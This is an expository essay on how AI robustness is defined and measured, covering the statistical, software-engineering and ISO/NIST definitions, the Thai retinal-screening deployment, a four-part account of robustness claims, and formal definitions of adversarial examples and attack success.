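# Defining and Measuring the Robustness of AI Systems

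## What "robust" has meant, and what official definitions say

Robustness is an AI system's ability to keep working properly when conditions differ from those its developers tested. Laws, technical standards and statements of principle all call for it. This general idea is easy to agree on, but researchers mean different things by "working properly" and consider different changes in conditions, so a system can be robust in one established sense and fragile in another.

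### Models, test sets and accuracy

Most current AI systems are built with machine learning. Instead of writing rules by hand, developers collect examples, called training data, and a training procedure adjusts a program until its outputs fit them. The finished program is called the model. In the simplest case, each example has a label that gives the right answer. A photograph of an eye, for instance, might be labeled with a specialist's verdict on whether it shows disease. The model then has to label photographs that no specialist has seen.

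To find out how well it does this, developers hold back some labelled examples, the test set, and count the correct answers. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, write the quantity that everyone really wants as

$$E(h) = \Pr_{x \sim D}[h(x) = c(x)]$$

Here $h(x)$ is the label the model gives to input $x$, $c(x)$ is the true label, and $D$ is the distribution of future inputs, meaning everything the model will meet in use, with each kind of input as common as it will be then. Nobody has the future inputs. What developers can compute is the share of $m$ test examples that the model gets right:

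$$\hat{E}(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) = c(x_i)]$$

This share is the model's accuracy. A model that labels 950 of 1,000 test photographs correctly has an accuracy of 95%.

Inferring $E$ from $\hat{E}$ is sound only if the test examples resemble the data the model will receive in use. Developers usually split one collection into training data and test data, so a high score shows that the model handles new examples of the kind already in the collection. Later data may differ, and Zhang and colleagues warn that test data usually fail to represent future data fully.

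### The Thai clinics

Researchers at Google Health ran into this problem in Thailand, which had only 200 retinal specialists to screen around 4.5 million patients for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes if it isn't caught early. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, which could take ten weeks. Google's model could identify signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result within ten minutes.

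The team installed the system in eleven clinics. According to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*, the developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and built it to reject any image below a certain quality. The nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients whose images were rejected, including some whose scans looked healthy to the nurse, had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), which is based on observations of the nurses at work and interviews with them, describes a tension between the model's quality thresholds and the images that a clinic short of resources produces.

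The grades may have been accurate despite the failure at the eleven clinics. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020, reports an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. Such a system could be called robust if robustness is judged by the correctness of its grades, but the system at the eleven clinics could not if it is judged by how many patients go home with a result.

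*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) lists the Thai case with three others: a pneumonia detector that relied on hooks at the edges of X-ray images, a coloured patch that disabled a vision system for self-driving cars, and a loan model that privileged applicants learned to game. The usual recommendation in all four cases is "more robustness", but a change that fixes one may not fix another. Better lighting in the clinic, for example, would not stop the coloured patch from disabling the vision system.

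### The word in statistics and in software

The confusion comes partly from statistics, where the word was used first. *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003) traces it to a 1953 article by the statistician George Box. Many textbook methods assume that data follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. Box observed that some tests are hardly affected when this assumption is false, while tests for comparing variances are affected a good deal. He called this insensitivity "robustness" to non-normality, and thought it worth giving up some statistical power to get it.

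Suppose five thermometer readings are 36.6, 36.7, 36.8, 36.9 and 37.0. Their average and median (the middle value) are both 36.8. If a clerk leaves out the decimal point in the last reading and enters 370, the average jumps to 103.4 but the median stays at 36.8. Even a small percentage of outlying data can make the average arbitrarily bad, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robust statistics*.

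The errors need not be so crude. In 1960 John Tukey compared two measures of spread, the standard deviation and the mean deviation. On perfectly normal data the mean deviation is only 88% as efficient, so it needs about 14% more data for the same precision. Tukey then mixed in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of observations from a normal distribution three times as wide:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,N(0,1) + \varepsilon\,N(0,9)$$

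The crossover is at an $\varepsilon$ of roughly 0.002, according to the large-sample formulas, so two such observations in a thousand, which nobody would spot by eye, are enough to make the supposedly inferior measure the better one.

Peter Huber, who built much of the later theory, complained that the word carried many, sometimes inconsistent, connotations. His textbook *Robust Statistics* (1981) defines it as "insensitivity to small deviations from the assumptions". Box's *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (1979) had instead defined it as insensitivity to departures "of a kind which occur in practice". Huber's definition limits the size of the departure, while Box's limits its kind. A large change can be ordinary, such as nightfall for a camera, and a tiny one can be so contrived that it would never happen by accident. Much of the later disagreement about AI is over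 whether to limit the size or the kind of change.

Software engineers use the word differently. In 1990 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) defined robustness as the degree to which software or hardware "can function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". The 2017 international vocabulary for the field kept this wording. Ladkin (2020), in *Robustness of software*, stresses that because robustness is a degree, an engineer can strictly ask only how robust a system is, not whether it is robust. Ladkin also separates invalid input from mistaken input. If a hospital database expects a living patient's temperature, −30 is invalid, and a well-built program will catch it. If the nurse measures 38 and types 36, the entry is wrong but valid, and robustness in the IEEE sense does not cover it. An advantage of this narrow definition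 is that engineers have mature techniques that can guarantee the property.

Outside engineering, the meaning of "robust" has often been unclear, with serious consequences. Ladkin's article is about Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system. In 2010 prosecutors told a jury that Horizon was "robust", apparently meaning that a user would notice any computer error. The jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a branch, and she went to prison; the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021. In a 2019 civil trial, the Post Office's barrister used "robust" to mean that errors were unlikely to cause lasting shortfalls in branch accounts. Neither meaning had much to do with invalid input. The judge in the civil trial found that Horizon could show transactions that had never taken place.

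Machine learning borrowed from the engineers and loosened the terms. Zhang and colleagues quote the IEEE definition and then, in what they call a similar spirit, measure robustness as

$$r = E(S) - E(\delta(S))$$

where $E(S)$ is the correctness of system $S$ and $\delta(S)$ is the same system after a disturbance to its data, its learning program or the software underneath. A small $r$ means a robust system. The word "invalid" has gone, and it had to go. A dim photograph of a retina is a valid image file of the right type and size, and nothing in its format marks the point at which it becomes too dim. Google's developers drew that line themselves when they set the quality threshold. On the IEEE definition one could even argue that the system passed in Thailand, because it caught inputs outside its accepted range and did not guess.

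### "Any circumstances" and "a variety of circumstances"

Official definitions for AI also drop the reference to invalid input. Two international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), which covers the layered models behind most modern AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines robustness in the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, using wording from ISO/IEC TS 5723. ISO/IEC 25059, a standard for the quality of AI systems, also defines robustness, and the software-quality site arc42 reproduces that definition.

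| Source of the definition | What should hold | Under which conditions |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE glossary (1990) | correct functioning | "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions" |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) | "its level of performance" | "any circumstances" |
| ISO/IEC 25059, in arc42 | "its level of functional correctness" | "any circumstances" |
| NIST (2023), from ISO/IEC TS 5723 | "its level of performance" | "a variety of circumstances" |

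Taken literally, "any circumstances" is a condition no useful model can meet. Suppose a model labels 90% of eye photographs correctly, then starts receiving only photographs of the sort it gets wrong. Its accuracy drops to zero. This is an extreme case of an ordinary event, a change in the mix of inputs. A companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), part 3 of the series, treats such a change as a robustness concern and gives the example of a speech recogniser whose speakers go from 50% to 80% men. A change in the mix can alter the accuracy of any model that is not always right or always wrong.

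Better engineering also cannot produce a model that is always right. Photographs of a healthy eye and a diseased eye taken in complete darkness will be identical, so whatever grade the model assigns to that image will be wrong for one of the patients. If the model assigns no grade, it has still failed to maintain its performance.

Testing faces a different problem, which is that there are too many possible inputs to try them all. A greyscale image of just 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about $10^{1888}$ different forms. The 2025 text acknowledges that the space of inputs can be "hard to explore exhaustively". Mathematical proof can sometimes cover a whole region of inputs at once, but somebody has to define the region first, and the phrase "any circumstances" doesn't define one.

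ISO and IEC probably never meant "any circumstances" as a standard that a system must meet. A note to the 2021 definition explains that the wording is broad so as not to exclude hardware failure and other problems unrelated to input data, which is a reasonable way to define a subject's scope. The 2025 draft repeats the phrase, but calls it a "general goal" and acknowledges that several related properties lie behind it. It distinguishes robustness inside the domain a system was built for from robustness outside it. For a system built to recognise German as spoken in Germany, a bad microphone is an in-domain problem and an Austrian speaker is an out-of-domain one. This distinction is more useful than the definition because it gives testers specific conditions to try, such as Austrian speech.

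NIST's wording has the opposite weakness, because a developer can meet it, perhaps too easily, when two circumstances already make a variety. If a company tested a retinal model with several cameras and on patients from several countries, and accuracy held up, it could truthfully report robustness under a variety of circumstances even if the model was no use in a clinic with bad lighting. Freiesleben and Grote argue more generally that a notion of robustness is hard to put into practice when the range of situations is unspecified. They would have people name what should stay stable and under which changes.

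NIST does add some guidance. It extends robustness to uses that were not initially anticipated, and wants a system in an unexpected setting to behave in ways that minimise potential harm to people. This makes limiting harm a second requirement, which can conflict with maintaining performance. A model that declines to grade a murky photograph has lost performance but may have prevented a wrong diagnosis, though the patient must then give up another day's work to travel to a specialist. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment, and its definition provides no basis for that choice. A framework meant for every sector could hardly specify them, and NIST is now revising the text.

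### The main families of definition

Researchers have mostly responded by picking a narrower property and defining that. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, summarised 380 papers, found the notion "ill-defined" across them, and identified two main branches, one concerned with adversarial changes and the other with natural ones. Statisticians had been in a similar position fifty years earlier, when Huber (1972), in *The 1972 Wald Lecture Robust Statistics*, was already reviewing "several possible concepts of robustness". With language models, which produce text in response to a request, a further family has joined the two branches. The definitions now in use fall roughly into these groups:

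- Stability under small input changes: the model's answer should survive any alteration of an input up to a fixed size, including alterations that an attacker has chosen to do the most damage.
- Performance under natural changes in the data: accuracy should hold up in a new hospital, a new season or a new population, where no one is trying to cause errors.
- Behaviour under changed requests or hostile users: a language model should give an equivalent answer when a user rewords a question, and should go on refusing a dangerous request however cleverly the user disguises it.

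## Robustness as a relation with four parts

All of these definitions name something that should stay the same and something that is going to change. Freiesleben and Grote build a general definition on this common shape. A complete claim, on their account, has four parts:

- the robustness target, which is what should stay stable;
- the modifier, which is what changes;
- the domain, which is the range of changes that the claim covers;
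- the tolerance, which is how far the target may move before the claim is false.

In symbols, a target $T$ is robust to a modifier $M$ if

$$\text{for all } m \in \mathcal{D}_M:\quad d\big(T,\; T_{\mid do(M=m)}\big) \le \alpha$$

Here $T$ is the target in the starting conditions, usually those of the original test. $\mathcal{D}_M$ is the domain, and $m$ is one value of the modifier within it. The function $d$ measures the distance between two states of the target, and $\alpha$ is the tolerance, which can be zero but not negative. The notation $do(M=m)$, from the theory of causality, means that somebody sets the modifier to $m$ rather than observing it at that value.

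The difference matters when, for example, a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients who are too ill to leave their beds. If a model does worse on the portable images, the cause may be the machine, or the patients may be harder to diagnose. To isolate the machine's effect, the hospital would have to take images of the same patients on both the portable machine and the standard one. A claim about that effect can be true even if nobody runs the experiment, because it is about what would happen if they did.

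The words "for all" make the definition strict, because one bad value of $m$ anywhere in the domain is enough to break it. They also make it a yes-or-no matter, whereas Ladkin insisted that robustness in software is a degree. The two are easy to reconcile. For a finite domain, the smallest tolerance at which the system passes is

$$\alpha^{*} = \max_{m \in \mathcal{D}_M} d\big(T,\; T_{\mid do(M=m)}\big)$$

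which is the largest movement of the target that any listed change produces. A tester can report $\alpha^{*}$ and let each user decide whether it is small enough.

### One X-ray classifier, several verdicts

In this fictional example, a classifier labels chest X-rays as showing pneumonia or not. Its accuracy on 1,000 adult patients is 92% with the hospital's usual scanner, A, 90% with scanner B and 89% with scanner C. The hospital may replace A with B or C, and will accept a change in accuracy of up to 4 percentage points. The largest change is 3 points, so the classifier's accuracy is robust to the choice of scanner. Each later row of the table changes one part of that claim.

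| Part changed | The claim (fictional numbers) | Largest change | Tolerance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accuracy holds with scanner B or C | 3 points | 4 points | Robust |
| Target | Each patient's label holds with scanner B or C | 11% of labels | 4% of labels | Not robust |
| Modifier | Accuracy holds when the patients are children | 9 points | 4 points | Not robust |
| Domain | Accuracy holds with scanner B, C or the portable D | 8 points | 4 points | Not robust |
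| Tolerance | Accuracy holds with scanner B or C | 3 points | 2 points | Not robust |

The second row is consistent with the first. With scanner C, 70 correct labels become wrong and 40 wrong labels become correct, so 110 of the 1,000 labels change, but the number of correct ones falls only from 920 to 890. A doctor comparing two scans of one patient might notice the changes, even though a manager reading the monthly accuracy figures would hardly see a difference.

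In the third row, the domain has to change along with the modifier because a domain is a range of values for some modifier. The fourth row has a real parallel in *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023), which found that models that cope better with a mild shift in the data do not necessarily cope better with a slightly stronger one.

The distance $d$ is arguably a fifth part. If $d$ is the absolute difference between two accuracies, a new scanner that raises accuracy from 92% to 97% makes the classifier "not robust" at a tolerance of 4 points. Hardly anyone would want that verdict, and most testers count only losses. The unit also matters. A fall from 92% to 89% is a loss of 3 points in accuracy, but it raises the number of errors from 80 to 110, which is an increase of more than a third. Freiesleben and Grote do say that the user must choose the distance function. It probably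 belongs with the tolerance, because a tolerance of 4 has no meaning until the user specifies what is being measured.

A more serious gap is that the formula sets no minimum standard of performance. A classifier that labels every patient healthy never changes its answer, so its predictions are robust to everything. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey, accepts this consequence and calls robustness "orthogonal to performance". Freiesleben and Grote instead treat good performance in ordinary conditions as a precondition, since a model that fails there has bigger problems than robustness. That is sensible, but their formula doesn't enforce it. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) builds a minimum standard into its definition. It limits how far a system's cost, meaning its error or loss, may move when conditions change, and separately sets a ceiling on the cost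 itself. The classifier that labels every patient healthy stays within the first limit but exceeds the ceiling.

### Why there is no single robustness score

The table suggests that a robustness claim can be tested only if all four parts are specified, and that the right way to specify them depends on what the system is for. If both are true, a system does not have a single robustness value the way a car has a weight.

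*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) gives the first statement a mathematical form. It considers a claim that allows performance to fall by more than $\varepsilon$ on at most a share $\delta$ of tasks. According to its theorem, the claim fails if one permitted change causes such a fall on any share of tasks above zero. The printed proof works only when $\delta$ is zero. If the claim allows such falls on 5% of tasks, a change that causes them on 1% does not refute it; the affected share has to exceed $\delta$. With that correction, the paper's conclusion still holds. Whether a claim is true depends on which changes and which mix of tasks it covers, so a claim that does not specify both is "semantically incomplete".

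Researchers increasingly describe robustness this way. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) defines it by "specified changes" and an "acceptable tolerance". *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) calls it "condition-specific", so evidence about one type of change establishes nothing about the others. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) separates "robustness of what" from "robustness to what".

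Robustness requirements depend on how a system is used. Freiesleben and Grote point out that deliberate attacks are a central worry for the makers of self-driving cars but may be irrelevant to an epidemiologist who predicts the spread of a virus. The epidemiologist's problem is that people who hear the forecast change their behaviour and so make it wrong. A tool that supports clinical decisions also needs a much tighter tolerance than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, offers a rule of thumb for setting the domain according to what people can reasonably expect to happen and the tolerance according to how serious errors would be.

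### The changes that nobody listed

That rule has a weakness, because some of the worst failures come from things nobody expected. A team testing a pneumonia classifier in 2018 could have carefully listed scanners, hospitals and age groups, but the domain would still have left out COVID-19.

*Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) explains why a longer list won't solve this. AI researchers have known for decades that nobody can write down every condition an action depends on. Starting a car, for example, depends on fuel, a charged battery and working parts, but also on there being no potato in the tail pipe. Even if a complete model of the world were possible, learning it would take an enormous amount of data. Dietterich therefore separates "known unknowns", which a system's model represents as uncertain, from "unknown unknowns", which the model leaves out.

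*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson et al., 2025) goes further, arguing that most work on robust machine learning protects against risks that an experimenter has already anticipated. It draws on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they can't. In one example, a system has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap. When it is given a new species whose measurements fall among those of the edible kinds, its training favors the answer "edible", whereas a sensible forager would leave the mushroom alone because it is unfamiliar.

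They also argue that preparing a system heavily for the listed changes can make it handle other changes worse. An aircraft that carries just enough fuel to reach its destination has a slight advantage on a normal day, but it has no reserve if something unexpected happens.

Lehman and colleagues quote the economist Milton Friedman, who rejected the distinction because we may treat people as if they assign a probability to every conceivable event. If that were right, every event would be on the list, though some would be very unlikely. They reply that a caveman had no basis for estimating when someone would invent the computer chip. Friedman's position is not much help to a tester anyway, because the tester still doesn't have a complete list.

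Those who want all four parts filled in have a better answer, which is to define the domain with a rule instead of a list. "Any scanner on sale in Europe" covers scanners the tester has never heard of, and "any alteration of up to this size" covers more images than anyone could inspect. Such rules cover unfamiliar examples of a familiar kind, but not new kinds of change, such as a new disease.

Testers can also keep the changes secret from the developers. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) wrote a set of new attacks on image classifiers and barred defences from training on the ones in the test. The eight core attacks include patterns of snowflakes, wood grain and coloured polygons, which a program adjusts to cause as many errors as possible. The score is the average accuracy across the eight. ResNet-50, a standard network, scored 1.6%.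 Training it to resist the attack most common in research, in which every pixel may change slightly, raised this to 10.0%, so preparing for a listed change helped somewhat with unlisted ones. But accuracy against the usual attack poorly predicted accuracy against the unfamiliar ones. ConvNeXt-V2, a larger network, scored 0% against the usual attack, compared with 38.9% for the specially trained ResNet-50, but its 19.2% on the unfamiliar attacks was higher than ResNet-50's 10.0%.

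This improves on testing only what the developers prepared for. However, the eight attacks are unforeseen only by the developers. The testers had to think of them, so the score omits anything the testers didn't imagine.

So a claim based on tests should still specify all four parts, since anyone who has run a test can name the changes they tried. But engineers who ask for robustness also want a margin for problems nobody has foreseen, just as spare fuel is worth carrying even if nobody can name the emergency. A classifier could pass every test on a well-chosen list and still lack that margin.

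A different target can cover some of the missing cases. A hospital can require the classifier to recognise images unlike any it has seen and pass them to a radiologist, rather than classify them accurately. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024), a progress report on the earlier lecture, lists the detection of anomalies and near misses among the things the field has learned about since. Lehman and colleagues caution that detecting a novelty doesn't determine how to respond to it, and that the right response may depend heavily on the setting. In the Thai clinics, refusing poor images meant that patients had to make another trip.

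### Whether one trait underlies all the kinds

Another objection to the claim that robustness depends entirely on the use is that the many kinds of robustness may come from a single ability. On this view, a system that truly understood X-rays would cope with new scanners, child patients and attackers, and one good test of that ability would be enough for every use.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) makes the best theoretical case for this. It proves that any agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model describes what causes what, in enough detail to work out the effects of interfering. For instance, a disease causes the shadow on an X-ray, so erasing the shadow would not cure the patient.

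An agent's regret measures how well it adapts. Regret is the gap between the agent's expected result and the best expected result possible in the same conditions. The proof presents the agent with a mixture of two interventions and varies the proportions until the agent's best decision switches. The proportion at the switch gives information about the underlying probabilities. With enough such switches, one can reconstruct both the causal diagram and its numerical parameters, for almost all decision tasks of the kind the theorem covers. The reconstruction is exact if regret is zero, and for small regret the error grows in proportion to the regret. The paper also proves the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

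This result is strong but narrower than the title might suggest. The theorems leave out changes to the agent's goal and cases where the agent's decisions alter the situation it is judging, as with the loan model that applicants learned to game. Selection bias and changes that introduce new variables don't fit naturally either. Researchers have already begun to address some of these limits. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with an extension to sequences of decisions, and itself studies agents that aren't told which conditions they are in.

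The theorem itself has four parts, which matters more for the question of a single score. Its target is the agent's expected result, its modifier is the process that generates the data, its domain is a precisely defined set of interventions, and its tolerance is a limit on regret. Most hospitals have a different tolerance in mind. Suppose a fault makes every X-ray so dark that the best possible reader would be right only 60% of the time. A classifier that also gets 60% has no regret, but its accuracy has fallen from 92%, so it doesn't meet a hospital's requirement for stable accuracy.

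Even if there were one underlying ability, the choice of target or tolerance would therefore depend just as much on use, but results on one kind of change would be a good predictor of results on another. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) suggested that researchers who study attacks and those who study ordinary image corruption were working on "essentially the same problem". However, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that robustness to artificial changes and robustness to natural ones were mostly uncorrelated.

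People can still compute a single number, as Kaufmann and colleagues do by averaging over eight attacks. But their average gives the snowflake and wood-grain attacks equal weight, at strengths the testers picked, and a hospital that faces neither problem would have no reason to adopt those weights.

### An umbrella word, or another name for something else

Freiesleben and Grote consider two views that would make their project a mistake. One is that "robustness" is an umbrella word for unrelated things. There is some evidence for this. Tocchetti and colleagues found the notion ill-defined, and according to *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024), different communities' understandings of the word "overlap only a little". The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a broad working definition that includes accuracy,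 factuality, safety and fairness.

They reply by showing that the four-part form fits both accuracy in a new hospital and single predictions under attack. It also fits the explanations that some tools give for a model's output, which neither main branch of research covers. These explanations can change when someone adds a little noise to the image or retrains the model. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) finds common structure in a different way. It recovers standard training methods as special cases of one scheme, in which the user picks a starting distribution of data, a set of permitted departures from it, and a rule for combining them into a single objective.

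This shared form is enough to refute the claim that the uses have no structure in common. But it is so general that it also describes a heavy table staying put in a draught, and two problems can share it without sharing a cause or a cure. Someone who holds the umbrella view could accept the formula and still be right that a defence against attackers may do nothing for the children's ward.

Some uses of "robust" also fit the formula badly. Dietterich wants systems to be robust to mistaken goals. His example is a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as soon as possible, which the car could interpret as permission to break the law. The formula compares a target before and after a change, but here the mistake is present from the start. One can make this example fit by imagining a better-worded command as the starting point, but the formula then adds little to the analysis.

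The other view is that robustness reduces to some better-understood concept. The main candidate is generalisation, a model's ability to handle examples it has not seen. Generalisation in the standard sense assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data. Freiesleben and Grote reply that robustness is about what happens when that assumption fails, so ordinary generalisation can't replace it. They reply similarly about extrapolation, which means predicting for inputs outside the range of the training data while the link between input and answer stays the same. That link can change too. For example, a dry cough and a lost sense of smell were much better signs of COVID-19 in 2020 than at the end of 2022.

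*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defends a version of the reduction that is harder to dismiss. It splits a model's total generalisation error into two parts,

$$R_p(f) = R_p^{(r)}(f) + R_p^{(g)}(f)$$

where the first term counts failures due to a lack of robustness and the second counts the rest. On this view, a model that breaks on abnormal inputs shows that its developers described the operating conditions badly. Aviation engineers already treat fragile software this way, as a fault in the requirements.

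This reduction works if the target is average accuracy and somebody knows the true distribution of future inputs. The quantity $E(h)$ that Zhang and colleagues would like to know then already includes every dark image and every attack in its proper proportion, and robustness is one component of it. But nobody has that distribution, and an attacker can change it after seeing the model. The reduction also doesn't help when the target is a single patient's label or an explanation. Many researchers still adopt it without arguing for it. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) criticizes evaluations for mostly measuring robustness through accuracy and other standard measures of task performance without theoretical justification.

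The last candidate is uncertainty, in the sense of estimating how likely various outcomes are. Freiesleben and Grote answer that such an estimate weights each situation by its probability, whereas robustness counts every situation in the domain equally. Suppose 60% of the fictional hospital's images will come from scanner B, 35% from C and 5% from the portable D, with losses of 2, 3 and 8 points. The expected loss is 2.65 points, which is within the tolerance of 4, but the classifier is not robust over the three scanners because its loss on D exceeds that tolerance.

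This contrast is less sharp than they make it sound. In the 2026 scheme for unifying training methods, taking the worst case is only one of the rules for combining changes, and a hospital can define robustness by a weighted average if its managers trust the weights. Often, though, they won't have reliable weights. If the hospital uses the portable scanner only when the wards are full, the scanner's share of images depends on the next epidemic, and the hospital can measure the 8-point loss long before anyone can say how often it will occur.

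## Stability under small input changes: rival formal definitions

Looking at the worst case makes most sense when someone chooses the change deliberately. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to an image's pixels could make a neural network mislabel it, although a person would see no real difference. Researchers call such an altered image an adversarial example. As Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody note in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), research on such attacks goes back at least to 2005, and the subject perhaps became popular because the image pairs looked so strikingly alike.

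Szegedy and colleagues measured robustness by the smallest change that flips the label:

$$\rho(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad h(x+\delta) \neq h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is again the model's label for input $x$, $\delta$ is the list of changes to the numbers that make up the input, and $\|\delta\|$ is the size of the change.

The size of a change to an input can be measured in several ways. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, horses and trucks, stores each photograph as 3,072 colour values, which researchers scale to run from 0 to 1. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any one value. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or ordinary straight-line distance. The usual budget $\varepsilon$ on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$, about 3% of the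 full range, and a common one for $\ell_2$ is 128/255, or about 0.5. Each budget allows changes that the other excludes. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 is within the $\ell_\infty$ budget but gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget, while a shift of 0.4 in a single value is within the $\ell_2$ budget but more than twelve times the $\ell_\infty$ one.

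The inputs within the budget form the norm ball around $x$:

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon\}$$

Aleksander Madry and colleagues built this ball into training. Ordinary training lowers the model's average loss, a number that is large when the model gives the right label a low probability. Their method lowers the average of the worst loss in each ball:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

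where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, $y$ for the label of $x$ and $L$ for the loss. The training program takes an image, works out for each pixel which direction raises the loss, moves a small step that way, and pulls back any value that has strayed outside the budget. After several such steps it adjusts the model to do better on the altered image, then moves on to the next. This is adversarial training.

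In the four-part form, the target is the label of a single input, the modifier is the input's values, the domain is the ball, and the tolerance is zero. The ball is convenient but not an obvious choice, because turning a photograph by a few degrees hardly matters to a person yet can change many pixels by far more than 8/255. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) use the ball as a standard benchmark and say that the right set of changes depends on the application.

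### Three ways to count a failure

Suppose an attacker turns $x$ into $x'$. To decide whether the attack worked, one has to compare the model's new label, $h(x')$, with something. Diochnos and colleagues found three different comparisons in use. With $c(x)$ as the true label of $x$, an attack succeeds if:

- the prediction changes, $h(x') \neq h(x)$, which is how Szegedy and colleagues counted;
- the prediction differs from the original input's label, $h(x') \neq c(x)$, which is how Madry and colleagues counted;
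- the prediction is wrong for the altered input, $h(x') \neq c(x')$.

They call these prediction change, corrupted instance and error region. The three always agree if the model classifies $x$ correctly and every point in the ball has the same true label as $x$. For a clear photograph of a truck and a tiny perturbation budget, both conditions seem safe to assume.

The definitions can disagree when the true label changes within the ball. Let $x$ be a temperature, let the true label be 1 when $x \ge 0$ and 0 below that, and let $\varepsilon = 0.3$. A perfect classifier outputs 1 at $x = 0.1$. The ball around this input runs from −0.2 to 0.4, so an attacker can move the input to −0.1, where the classifier outputs 0. This output differs from both the original prediction and the original label, so the classifier fails under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. It passes under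 the error-region definition because 0 is the correct label for −0.1.

Suppose a faulty classifier outputs 1 only from 0.2 upwards, and we test it at $x = -0.15$. It outputs 0 throughout the ball, which runs from −0.45 to 0.15. This matches both its output at $x$ and the correct label for $x$, so it passes the prediction-change and corrupted-instance tests. It fails the error-region test because the correct label at 0.1, which is inside the ball, is 1.

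Single points might be flukes. If inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the shares on which an attacker succeeds are as follows.

| Classifier | Ordinary errors | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (cut-off at 0) | 0% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Faulty (cut-off at 0.2) | 10% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Constant (always 1) | 50% | 0% | 50% | 65% |

Neither the prediction-change definition nor the corrupted-instance definition distinguishes the perfect classifier from one that mislabels a tenth of its inputs. The constant classifier scores best of the three under prediction change, even though it does not use the temperature.

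The right comparison depends on what the attacker has altered. If the attacker tampers with the thermometer so that 0.1 degrees reads as −0.1, the water is still above freezing, and the classifier should answer for the real temperature. The corrupted-instance comparison applies here, and the perfect classifier's errors near zero are real failures, though no classifier could avoid them all. If the water itself cools to −0.1, the answer should change, and only the error-region comparison gives a sensible result.

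Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default. They use simple yes-or-no rules to show how much the definitions can differ. In a fictional example, applicants deserve a grant if they meet four conditions, but a classifier has learned to require those four plus 36 irrelevant ones. If applicants have a one-half chance of meeting each condition, the classifier rejects nearly everyone. It takes about 20 changes to a typical application to make the classifier approve it, but only about two to make the classifier wrong, because the application then meets the four relevant conditions and the classifier still rejects it. The classifier therefore looks about ten times as robust under the prediction-change definition as under the error-region definition.

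Classifiers can still be vulnerable under the error-region definition. For inputs made of random bits, the same paper proves that an attacker can raise any classifier's error rate from 1% to 50% by changing about 117 bits in an input of 10,000. Only a classifier with no errors is immune. The proof does not cover photographs, because they are not random bits.

Error region is hard to apply in practice because it requires the true label of every altered input, and nobody has labelled those. Prediction change requires no labels, and corrupted instance requires only those that come with the test set. Most published robust accuracy figures use corrupted instance. Some proposals avoid the problem by counting an attack only if the prediction is wrong for both the original and the altered input. The perfect classifier then passes everywhere, but the faulty one also passes at −0.15, since its only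 mistake there comes after the true label has changed.

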